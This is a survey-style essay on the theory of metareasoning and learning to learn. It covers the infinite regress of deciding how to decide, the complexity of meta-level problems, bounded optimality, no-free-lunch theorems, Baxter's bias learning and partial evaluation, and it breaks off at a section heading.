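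Economists meet the regress when they explain people's imperfect choices by the effort of finding better ones. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks why such people would choose their decision procedures perfectly. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Lipman drops the assumption of logical omniscience, so the agent assigns probabilities to both values until it does the calculation, even though one of them is logically impossible.

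You could also try a calculator or buy a book of algorithms, but you may not know whether the calculator can handle the number or whether the book would help. Lipman models this situation in stages. He starts with the available actions and the agent's uncertainty about them, adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, then adds the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. He asks whether this process reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about anything in the set.

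The finite levels are generally not enough, because a procedure that uses a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without limit does not belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continues with a transfinite sequence, which has stages after all the finite ones, and proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point. The proof requires a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Otherwise there would be so many possible computations that no set of states could represent the agent's uncertainty about all of them. With stricter limits, which a physical computer would presumably meet, the finite levels are enough.

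Lipman assumes that at the fixed point the agent takes whichever option looks best to it. There is no further decision to make, because every way of deciding better is already among the options. The agent may still be badly wrong about which option is best. Lipman, not the agent, works through the levels, in order to describe the agent's situation correctly. His theorem shows that economists can consistently model a limited agent as choosing the decision procedure that looks best to it, but not that the agent has a meta level or how to build one.

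An agent in the real world has to stop much sooner. In one online essay, an agent takes time off from acting to look for a faster algorithm and quickly finds one. It then designs a procedure for deciding when to do such research, a procedure for improving that procedure, and so on until a predator eats it. The essay divides what an agent relies on into an interior, which the agent has tested against alternatives, and a boundary, which it hasn't. Limited resources stop the regress at the boundary but leave the agent with no justification for the part of itself that everything else depends on.

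Several people replied to the essay with possible solutions:

- The agent could have a single decision procedure that it applies to itself, so that higher levels need no new machinery. The essay's author answered that any procedure capable of this must have many internal parts, and that those parts make small choices without consulting the whole.
- Higher levels may bring smaller and smaller gains while their cost multiplies. People who tune the settings of a learning program rarely bother to tune the settings of the tuning program. The person who made this argument conceded that diminishing returns are an assumption that experience supports, not something anyone can prove.
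- The designer could justify the boundary from outside. In this proposal, the agent has a fixed core that learns which programs are worth running on an attached computer, and the designer proves a limit on the core's regret.

In each of these proposals, the agent runs some part of itself without first reasoning about whether to run it. This answers the objection that a meta level leads to an infinite regress, but it also weakens the case that an agent needs a meta level. If the top level can work well with nothing above it, an object level might too.

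### Dividing time between planning and execution

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, stop the regress at the third level with a formula. They consider an agent that can plan how to solve a problem before it starts solving it. Its total time is

```
t  =  t_e  +  t_m  +  t_mm
```

where t_e is the time it spends solving the problem, t_m is the time it spends planning the solution, and t_mm is the time it spends deciding how to divide the rest. Horvitz and Breese derive formulas for the best division in advance, so the agent only has to put in a few numbers. This makes t_mm a small constant.

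Suppose a job takes 100 seconds without planning, and each second of planning adds 4 per cent of the original speed. After 25 seconds of planning, the agent works twice as fast and finishes in another 50 seconds, for a total of 75, which is the shortest possible. The meta level therefore saves 25 seconds minus t_mm. If each second of planning added 1 per cent or less, the agent would do best to start work immediately.

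The same approach gives a rule for when to stop thinking. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, the value of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−0.1t</sup>, which rises quickly and then levels off towards 1. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.04, the agent should stop after 9.16 seconds, with a net value of 0.23. If this reduction doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, with a net value of 0.02. Deciding when to stop takes 0.01 seconds in both cases.

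The third level takes so little computation because the agent is given the rate at which its answers improve. Someone has to measure that rate beforehand, and it has to hold for the next problem. A companion paper from the same year, *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, tested the approach on networks of linked probabilities, where a program can spend time looking for a better way to organise a calculation before carrying it out. The benefit of adding a meta level depended heavily on how fast the solution lost value with delay.

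### How hard the meta-level problem is

Without such formulas, choosing the best computations can be extremely difficult. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, so no algorithm can solve all cases of it in polynomial time unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

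In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) classify three problems that they expect most real meta-reasoning systems to face in some form.

| Problem | What the agent decides | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Performance profiles | How to divide its thinking time among several problems, each with its own anytime algorithm | NP-complete |
| Action evaluation | Which of several options to examine first | NP-hard |
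| State disambiguation | Which questions to ask to find out what situation it is in | PSPACE-hard; still NP-hard if each situation allows only one answer to each question |

In their example of the first problem, a newspaper company has a few hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all its time on the third city, which saves 4 units. The problem is NP-complete even if the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save. The difficulty comes from algorithms that must run for a long time before they produce any improvement. If returns diminished instead, Boddy and Dean's method would find the best schedule in polynomial time.

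The second problem is hard because the agent doesn't know what it will find. A robot can dig at one of three sites, or not dig, which is worth 1. Site A has a one in eight chance of holding gold, worth 5. Site B has an even chance of holding silver, worth 3, and site C has an even chance of holding copper, worth 2. An empty site is worth nothing. Testing for silver takes three units of time, testing for gold or copper takes two, and the robot has five. The best plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds silver, only gold could be better, so it should then test for gold. Otherwise it should test for copper. Problems of this kind are NP-hard even when the agent can examine each option at most once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

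In the third problem, a robot reaches a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and the wrong move would destroy it. One test is to drop something and listen for it to land. This test alone can never identify the gap, so the robot shouldn't use it if there is time for only one test, but with time for two it should start with this one and use the result to choose the second. An agent that valued each test by its immediate benefit would miss this plan, for the same reason that the single-step agent stopped too early in the two-part problem.

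Conitzer and Sandholm say that these results are not an argument against meta-reasoning. The results apply to the hardest cases and to exact solutions, so fast approximations may still work well. They do rule out requiring a bounded agent to choose its computations optimally in every case, because it may not have time to do so on large problems. If the best bounded agent has a meta level, that level must usually be approximate.

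### Thinking while the world moves

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that have to choose between planning and acting. One example is a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. The paper describes the agent's situation by the state of the world and the state of its planning program. At each step the agent either lets the planner run a little longer, while the world may change, or takes the action the planner currently recommends.

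Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for this combined problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner until it finishes. A bounded agent often doesn't have time to run the planner to completion, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds beside Conitzer and Sandholm's. They point out that their method may have to solve the original problem completely to decide how long the agent should spend on it. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will behave. And since meta-reasoning takes significant time, the agent has to decide how much of it to do, which brings back the regress. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal meta-reasoning is impractical.

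Their practical alternative uses a planner that keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action and lowers it as planning continues. The meta level uses Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption and also assumes that the next round of planning will lower each bound by no more than the last round did. The agent plans for another round if that looks worthwhile under these assumptions. It repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still plan for many rounds.

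Lin and colleagues also define the metareasoning gap, the expected cost of following the agent's initial policy divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. A gap of 1 means that metareasoning cannot improve on the initial policy. They cannot calculate the optimal metareasoning policy, so they report an upper bound on the gap, calculated from the best policy for an agent whose planning adds no cost.

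They tested the method on a 100-by-100 grid, where winds help or hinder the agent on its way to a goal. They compared the method with simple rules, such as planning only at the start for a fixed number of rounds, and ran each method 1,000 times in each condition.

| Setting | Cost of initial policy | Lowest possible cost | Upper limit on gap | Result for the meta-level agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
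| Changeable winds, varying cost of planning | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat the best simple rule at every setting |
| Changeable winds, varying cost of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat the best simple rule at every setting |
| Planning and moving very costly on the first square | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Closed much of the gap |
| Wind carries the agent off while it plans | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | Little improvement |
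| The same, with an extra wind towards the goal | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than without the extra wind |

These results support the helpfulness claim in settings where the initial policy is poor and planning is fairly safe. The fourth setting is a counterexample to any broader claim, because planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was nearly optimal there. The meta-level agent did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind carried it into an unfamiliar square, where it had to plan again and drifted further off course. However, the best number of rounds for the simple rule varied between settings, and the rule provides no way to find it. The gap at the starting square is also an imperfect guide, because in the last two rows the agent did better in the setting with the smaller gap. Lin and colleagues explain that the extra wind made it easier to recover from planning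 at the wrong time.

### The best program for a machine

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging whole programs. Russell and Subramanian define the best program as

```
l_opt  =  argmax V(l, M, E)   over all programs l that M can run
```

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments the agent might face, and V is the average utility of running program l on M in those environments. If a program has a meta level, or several, the time they take is part of its running time and affects its score. At least one best program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs. Eight megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> of them. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one gets the best average results under tournament rules. The definition doesn't provide a way to find it.

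The definition also doesn't mention a meta level, and in simple environments the best program has none. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail-sorting machine that must read the address on each letter and send it to the right bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure every time. A meta level that took more than a second to choose a procedure would leave too little time for that one. Russell and Subramanian prove that for any known deadline, the best program runs the single most rewarding procedure that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program again runs a single procedure, the one with the highest average reward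 after that reduction.

These theorems compare only programs that run a fixed sequence of procedures on every letter. A program that looks at the letter before choosing how to read it is not in the comparison, and sometimes such a program would be better. Imagine a machine with a quick reader and a slow one, where time costs 0.1 per second:

- The quick reader takes 1 second and earns 0.9 on printed addresses but only 0.3 on handwritten ones.
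- The slow reader takes 4 seconds and earns 0.9 on both.
- A check that tells print from handwriting takes half a second.

| Program | All letters printed | Half printed, half handwritten |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always use the quick reader | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Always use the slow reader | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Check, then choose a reader | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The check wastes time when the mail is uniform, but it is worth having for mixed mail if it takes less than 1.5 seconds. So whether the best program chooses among its computations depends on how much the problems vary and how quickly the program can tell them apart. Even the program with the check might not satisfy the strong reading of the requirement, because it looks at the envelope and follows a rule, without representing the value of using either reader.

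Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist who works on anytime algorithms, concludes that meta-reasoning is useful to a bounded agent but not required by definition. A common reply is that someone did the meta-reasoning beforehand, as with the chess program coded to stop at eight moves. The mail sorter's designer compared three procedures with a 6-second deadline. In other cases, a training process tries many programs and keeps the ones that use their time well.

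The reply is right about where many good fixed rules come from, but it changes the claim from saying that the agent must reason about its computations to saying that something must have selected a good program. The new claim is compatible with an agent that has no meta level. If a training process selected the program, the selection may not have involved reasoning, since trial and error can favour a fast program without anything estimating the value of a computation.

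The reply is stronger when the designer cannot foresee what the agent will face. A rule that works for today's mail may fail when the mix of letters changes, which is a good reason to expect agents in varied and changing environments to adjust how they think. But the mail sorter could adjust by trial and error, using whichever reader has recently done better, without representing why that reader is better.

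### What a proof of necessity looks like

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a necessity theorem about a different ability, modeling the environment. Any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which the paper defines as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

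Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions.
- The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
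- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The assumptions don't mention how the agent works or how it was trained. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate. The error is then at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. This limit shrinks as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals.

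In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For example, suppose a robot faces a door that sometimes sticks. It can press a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times in its next ten tries, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than k times. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome. If it presses blue when k is 6 and red when k is 7, the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues construct similar goals for every state and action, and so recover the whole model from the agent's choices. An agent without this information would pick the wrong bet often enough to violate the assumption that it is competent.

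They also show that the requirement does not extend to agents whose goals all concern the very next step. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. They could still recover fairly accurate models from these agents, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

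*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also shows that for non-random agents, competence at goals with just two alternatives is enough. However, the proof for partly observed environments relies on the agent having unlimited time to wander at random until it reaches the right state. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false. Bounded agents nearly always face such a penalty.

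The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. Even this weaker conclusion needs careful definitions. Richens and colleagues criticise the 1970 "good regulator theorem", which is supposed to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. They argue that it counts any fixed rule from states to actions as a model, even one that assigns the same action to every state. A theorem about meta-reasoning could fail in the same way if it counted every program that stops at a sensible time as having a meta level.

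Richens and colleagues' assumptions also allow an agent with no meta level. A table listing the best action for every goal and every stage of progress towards it would satisfy all the assumptions. Its entries would contain a world model, but using the table would involve no reasoning about computations. The strong reading of the generality claim is therefore false for this family of tasks. The table does not refute the efficiency claim, because no realistic machine could store it. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals, each of which needs an entry, grows doubly exponentially with their length.

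Neither theorem is about meta-reasoning. No comparable theorem on meta-reasoning from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, although a thorough search might find one. To support the efficiency claim, such a theorem would have to fix a budget of time and memory and define a meta level strictly enough to exclude a rule like "stop after eight moves". It would also have to cover every table and learned habit that fits within the budget.

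## Theory: learning how to learn

A table that lists the best action for every situation requires no meta-reasoning, but whoever fills it in has to know the best actions. An agent that doesn't know them has to learn them, and the argument for meta-learning is that no fixed way of learning suits every task. People who make this argument usually cite David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in the 1990s.

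### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and each has one of two labels. A learner A is any rule that takes m labelled examples and predicts the labels of the other inputs. Then, for every learner,

```
(1/|F|) · Σ_f E[ error of A on unseen inputs | f, m ]  =  1/2
```

where F is the set of all possible ways to label the inputs, |F| is their number, and f is one of them. The error is the share of wrong predictions. Averaged over F, the most careful statistical method does no better than tossing a coin.

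*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous mornings. Three days have eight possible histories. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. These counts are the same for "always expect tasty" and "expect the opposite of yesterday", so neither rule is better across all the histories. Whatever a rule predicts for tomorrow, it is wrong in half of the histories that fit the past.

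The average gives every labelling equal weight, and critics object that this assumes its conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that if all labellings are equally likely, past examples carry no information about new ones, so learning is impossible. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) calls this prior "induction-hostile". In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) replies that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. He also has a version of the theorem that averages over priors, in which a learner that beats another under some priors does correspondingly worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that giving all priors equal weight needs as much justification as giving all labellings equal weight.

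They prefer a weaker statement that requires no averaging: for every learner, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This is enough to show that no learner is best everywhere.

The No Free Lunch theorem also applies to an agent that uses its past results to choose a learning method, because that agent is still a rule that turns data into predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent should learn how to learn. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two scientists with the same list of favourite methods. One uses cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and choosing the method that predicts it best. The other chooses the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all labellings, they do equally well. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same point about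 any attempt to escape the problem by moving to a higher level, since a procedure for choosing procedures is itself a procedure.

So the theorem is a poor argument for meta-learning. If every labelling is equally likely, learning how to learn is as useless as any other learning. A fixed learner might be good enough if some labellings are much more likely than others and it suits the likely ones.

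Schurz has a better argument for learning which method to trust. His "meta-inductive" learner follows a set of other predictors and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. Wolpert accepts that such methods are guaranteed limited regret compared with the best predictor in the set, without any assumption about probabilities. This guarantee is compatible with his theorem, which compares the average errors of learners considered separately. He adds that the guarantee weakens as the set grows. It is also worth little if every predictor in the set is poor.

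### One bias for many tasks

A learner's bias is whatever makes it prefer some predictions to others that fit the data equally well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single bias, a preference for simplicity, suits most of the problems people care about. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. For a random string of bits, the chance that a program at least ten bits shorter can produce it is at most 1 in 512. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried to well below the size that random labels would need.

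They also found that neural networks share this preference. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks generalised well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

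The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if nobody specifies what kind. No computer can run it exactly, but it is a serious problem for the claim that generality requires a separate process of learning to learn. Its prior never changes, but it can treat a lifetime of tasks as a single stream of data. If the tasks have something in common, the shortest programs for the stream will exploit it, so the learner will improve from task to task without any meta level.

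A learner with a fixed preference for simplicity may still need a lot of data. In one of the error bounds that Goldblum and colleagues use, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the shortest program for the solution. An agent can write a shorter program if it already has the right building blocks, which it can get from earlier tasks.

### Learning a bias from related tasks

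Jonathan Baxter worked out how much data this can save. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) describes his model in full. The learner draws n tasks from an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks, and then m examples of each task. One environment might consist of recognising different people's faces, with each person as a separate task.

The learner's bias is its hypothesis space, the set of solutions it is willing to consider. Baxter gives the learner a family of these spaces, and it looks for one that contains a good solution to every task it has seen. If n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

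```
average error on new tasks  ≤  average error on the n sampled tasks  +  ε
```

where both sides use the best solution in the chosen space for each task.

Baxter applies this to a neural network in which all the tasks share a set of features, such as the distance between the eyes. Computing the features takes W adjustable weights. Each task then combines k features in its own way, which takes about k more weights. Apart from constant factors, the requirements are

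```
n  ≥  (1/ε²) · [ W log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ]
m  ≥  (1/ε²) · [ (k + 1 + W/n) log(1/ε) + (1/n) log(1/δ) ]
```

For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples per task is therefore roughly proportional to k + W/n. Each task needs enough data to fit its own k weights, while all n tasks share the burden of fitting the W common ones. Suppose k is 10 and W is 10,000. Without the constants, the figures are:

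| Number of tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

Learning the 10,000 tasks separately would take about 100 million examples. Once the learner has the features, a new task from the same environment takes about 10 examples. But the first requirement means the learner needs something like 10,000 tasks before the theorem guarantees that its features will work on new ones.

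The guarantee applies to the average error across tasks, so the learner can still do very badly on some of them. If the average error is 5 per cent, for example, the error could be 20 per cent or more on up to a quarter of the tasks.

These figures are upper limits on the data required, and *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) points out that an upper limit alone can't prove that learning tasks together takes less data than learning them separately. Baxter later proved a matching lower limit for networks whose features are either on or off. Baxter and Peter Bartlett also found some experimental support when they trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and successfully used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

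The model gives meta-learning a clear purpose, but only under certain conditions. Learning many tasks together brings no advantage if the learner knows the true prior over tasks or if the tasks have no features in common. Someone also still has to choose the family of hypothesis spaces, which Baxter calls the "hyper-bias". *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) argues that this is usually much easier than choosing the bias itself, because it is enough to suppose that good features exist without knowing what they are. Baxter counts only examples, not computing time, so the result supports a claim about data efficiency. An agent with plenty of data and little computing power might not benefit.

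### Learning without changing weights

Meta-learning can also produce a whole learning algorithm. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains how, using the example of a biologist who has discovered a new insect species and wants to predict the length of the next specimen. Suppose the average lengths of insect species are normally distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The biologist measures specimens of 16, 12 and 15 cm. Before the first measurement, the best prediction is 10 cm. Bayes' rule changes it to 14.2 cm after the first measurement, 13.3 cm after the second and 13.8 cm after the third.

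A programmer can train a recurrent neural network to make these predictions without giving it Bayes' rule:

1. Choose a species at random and generate a series of lengths for it.
2. Give the network the lengths one at a time. After each one, the network outputs a probability distribution for the next.
3. Score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the length that came next.
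4. Adjust the network's weights slightly to improve the score, then start again with a new species.

The weights change slowly over thousands of species, so they come to reflect what species have in common. The network has to keep information about the current species in its activations, the temporary values it carries from one step to the next. After training, the programmer can freeze the weights and the network will still learn about a new species, because each measurement changes its activations.

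A simpler example shows why Bayesian prediction gets the best score. Suppose each task is a coin. Half of the coins land heads 80 per cent of the time, and the other half land heads 20 per cent of the time. If the first toss is heads, the coin is probably one of the first kind, and Bayes' rule gives a 68 per cent chance that the next toss will be heads. In training, 68 per cent of the coins that start with heads will land heads again. A network that predicts 68 per cent after a first head gets an average score of −0.627, compared with −0.667 for predicting 80 per cent and −0.693 for predicting 50 per cent.

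The general proof, which Binz and colleagues take from a 1975 theorem by John Aitchison, compares the Bayesian prediction p with any other prediction r:

```
E[ log p(next | past) ] − E[ log r(next | past) ]  =  E[ KL(p ‖ r) ]  ≥  0
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only if they are the same, so no learner can beat the Bayesian one on average over the training distribution.

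A real network can reach this optimum only if it is flexible enough to represent the Bayesian predictions and training finds the right weights. A large enough network meets the first condition. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees the second, but they cite experiments by Rabinowitz (2019) and by Mikulik and others (2020) in which similarly trained networks often came very close to Bayesian inference. Their own network also came very close on the insect problem.

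Later work has extended the method to harder problems. Binz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which a meta-trained network handled new combinations in complex language tasks much as people do. They also note that the method works where exact Bayesian calculation doesn't. The programmer needs only samples, such as a database of insect measurements, and doesn't have to specify a prior. When the network chooses actions and receives rewards, the same approach produces a network with its own reinforcement learning algorithm, a method of learning from rewards by trial and error.

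### Hidden variables that combine

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) defines "meaningful" intelligence as meta-learning, from reward, how to perform inference in environments with compositional hidden structure. "Compositional" means that the environment consists of parts that can occur in new combinations. For example, the amount of light outside depends on both the season and the time of day, so someone who has learned how the seasons work can estimate the time more accurately from the light.

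The benefit of learning the parts separately grows quickly with their number. With 100 hidden variables, an agent that learned every pair from scratch would have to learn 4,950 pairs, while an agent that learned a reusable description of each variable would have to learn 100 descriptions.

Schwarcz tests the idea in an artificial environment where an agent must infer the value of one hidden variable from a series of noisy signals. The signals depend on how several variables interact. He compares a Bayesian observer that tracks all the variables jointly with one that treats each separately. "Factorization regret" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two observers' beliefs about the hidden variable. It measures how much an agent loses by ignoring the interactions.

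In the first experiment, Schwarcz gave the networks information about how the variables interact. A fully trained recurrent network matched the joint observer. An echo state network, which has fixed random internal connections and trains only its output layer, did only as well as the observer that ignored interactions. Like that observer, it sometimes became confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated. With only one variable, and so no interactions, the two networks performed equally well.

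This shows that training the memory itself can matter a great deal, but it's weak evidence that networks discover Bayesian inference, because Schwarcz trained them directly on the joint observer's answers. The second experiment is more relevant because the agent had to learn the interactions, and the only feedback on its choice was whether it was correct. A second network helped by learning to reconstruct the signals. The agent learned to handle combinations made up entirely of variables that had never been its target in training. This worked only if the environment contained enough variables, and removing the second network made learning significantly worse.

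The definition stipulates that intelligence requires meta-learning, much as the definitions of general intelligence that include self-monitoring stipulate that it requires self-monitoring. The experiments can't settle whether intelligence requires meta-learning in any other sense. No network can beat the joint observer in the first experiment, yet that observer is a fixed calculation that Schwarcz wrote by hand, and it involves no meta-learning.

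### The fixed procedure behind the learner

In all these examples, a fixed outer procedure produces the learner. Binz and colleagues' training program uses the same rule for adjusting weights throughout, and that rule is not written to perform Bayesian inference or learning to learn. The ability emerges because the tasks vary, the network has a memory, and the score rewards good predictions about new tasks, so an agent may learn how to learn without anyone intending it to.

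This weakens the claim that designers must build in a separate mechanism for meta-learning. But the outer procedure did the meta-learning, before the insect network's weights were frozen. Once they are frozen, the network has a fixed way of learning, just as the mail sorter had a fixed way of reading addresses.

The difference matters when the tasks change. Suppose the insect learner has to predict the lengths of snakes, and every snake is 300 cm long. A perfect Bayesian learner for the insect distribution would predict 211 cm after one snake and 263 cm after three, because it would still expect a species' average to be near 10 cm. A real network might do worse, since it never trained on anything like this. To do better, the agent would have to learn a new prior by keeping the outer procedure running, or start with a prior broad enough to include snakes.

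An agent that meets new families of tasks, and has few examples of each, has good reason to keep learning what they have in common. Baxter's figures show how much data this can save. But the agent could learn this in the ordinary way over a long enough history, as Solomonoff induction does, without a part that represents its own learning method. Some designs also let the agent revise the outer procedure, including Vanessa Kosoy's recursive meta-learning and programs that rewrite their own code. The agent still starts with some procedure it didn't learn, however many levels it can revise.

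### Agents that design learning agents

Designing learning agents is a more deliberate ability. Alexander argues that an artificial general intelligence should have it because people do. He was replying to *Reward is enough*, in which David Silver and others conjecture that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agents could lead to artificial general intelligence. Alexander argues that if reward is enough for general intelligence, there should be an environment that rewards agents for designing agents.

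Examples of other skills can't settle the matter. If someone shows that an agent can learn chess, Alexander can ask whether an agent can learn to design an agent that learns chess, then whether an agent can learn to design that designer, and so on without end.

He proposes an environment that might cut this process short:

1. The environment picks a random number k and asks the agent to use exactly k keystrokes to write a new agent, along with a proof that the program really is an agent.
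2. It measures how good the new agent is.
3. It gives the measurement to the original agent as a reward, then repeats the process.

Fixing k stops the agent from collecting quick rewards by producing trivial programs. The proof is needed because a program that loops forever could stall the measurement, and no general method can determine which programs are agents.

The difficulty is measuring intelligence. The best-known candidate, Legg and Hutter's measure of performance across all computable environments, cannot be computed. Alexander suggests trying computable approximations, though in 2021 he doubted that the results would be dramatic. A set of test tasks would be more practical, but the parent could build the answers into the child. Alexander similarly argues that an environment that rewards agents for typing out one particular program would teach them nothing about design. Testing each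 child on tasks the parent had never seen would reduce the problem.

His requirement of a direct reward is also too strict. He argues that an agent rewarded for something else might find a way to avoid designing agents. This means we can't count on the agent learning to design agents, but it could still do so as a by-product of learning to program.

Alexander doesn't count memory-based meta-learning as designing an agent, even though reinforcement learning can produce a network that contains its own reinforcement learning algorithm. He says that updating your own behaviour is no more designing an agent than reading a book is designing a human being, so the agent has to write the code.

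This makes his test a good one for meta-computation, but an agent could pass it without changing how it learns, just as an engineer can design a program that learns quickly without becoming a faster learner.

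## Theory: programs that search for and rewrite programs

Programs that read and write other programs are almost as old as the computer. According to *The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024), Corrado Böhm's 1952 doctoral thesis contained a compiler (a program that translates other programs) written in the language it translates. Later researchers asked how much a machine could gain from reading and writing programs, and whether a program could analyse code to find the best way to solve a problem or to improve itself.

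### Specialising a program

Suppose a program raises any number b to any power e by multiplying in a loop. Someone who only needs cubes can do without the loop:

```
power(b, e):   result = 1
               repeat e times:  result = result · b
               return result

cube(b):       return b · b · b
```

A partial evaluator makes this change automatically. It takes the general program and the known part of the input, here e = 3. It carries out every step that depends only on that part and outputs a program that takes the rest of the input. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2016) works through the same example for squares. Specialising takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the new program will run often enough. The benefit also depends on which input is known. Knowing b but not e saves almost nothing, because e determines how many multiplications there are.

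In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura saw what happens when the general program is an interpreter. An interpreter takes two inputs, a source program and some data, and carries out the source program on the data step by step. If mix is a partial evaluator, then

```
target     =  mix(interpreter, source)
compiler   =  mix(mix, interpreter)
generator  =  mix(mix, mix)
```

The target program does what the source program does, but is written in the partial evaluator's output language, so mix has translated it. Translating many programs this way means giving mix the same interpreter each time. Specialising mix to that interpreter saves work and produces a compiler. For someone who wants compilers for many languages, specialising mix to itself produces a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler. These equations are known as the Futamura projections.

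The Futamura projections were only equations until 1984, when Neil Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard's group in Copenhagen made mix, a partial evaluator that could usefully process itself. The difficulty was deciding, at each function call, whether to make the call immediately or leave it for the finished program. The group first had mix decide as it ran, using increasingly complicated rules. When they applied mix to itself, it either never finished (one run filled the department's disk) or did too little.

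The breakthrough came when they made these decisions in advance. Annotations, at first partly written by hand, marked which operations mix should carry out and which it should leave. Sestoft and Søndergaard say that deciding in advance generally produces less specialisation than deciding along the way, but it worked much better for self-application. Making more decisions at run time doesn't always make a program more capable, even one built to analyse programs.

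### Turchin and the extra level of control

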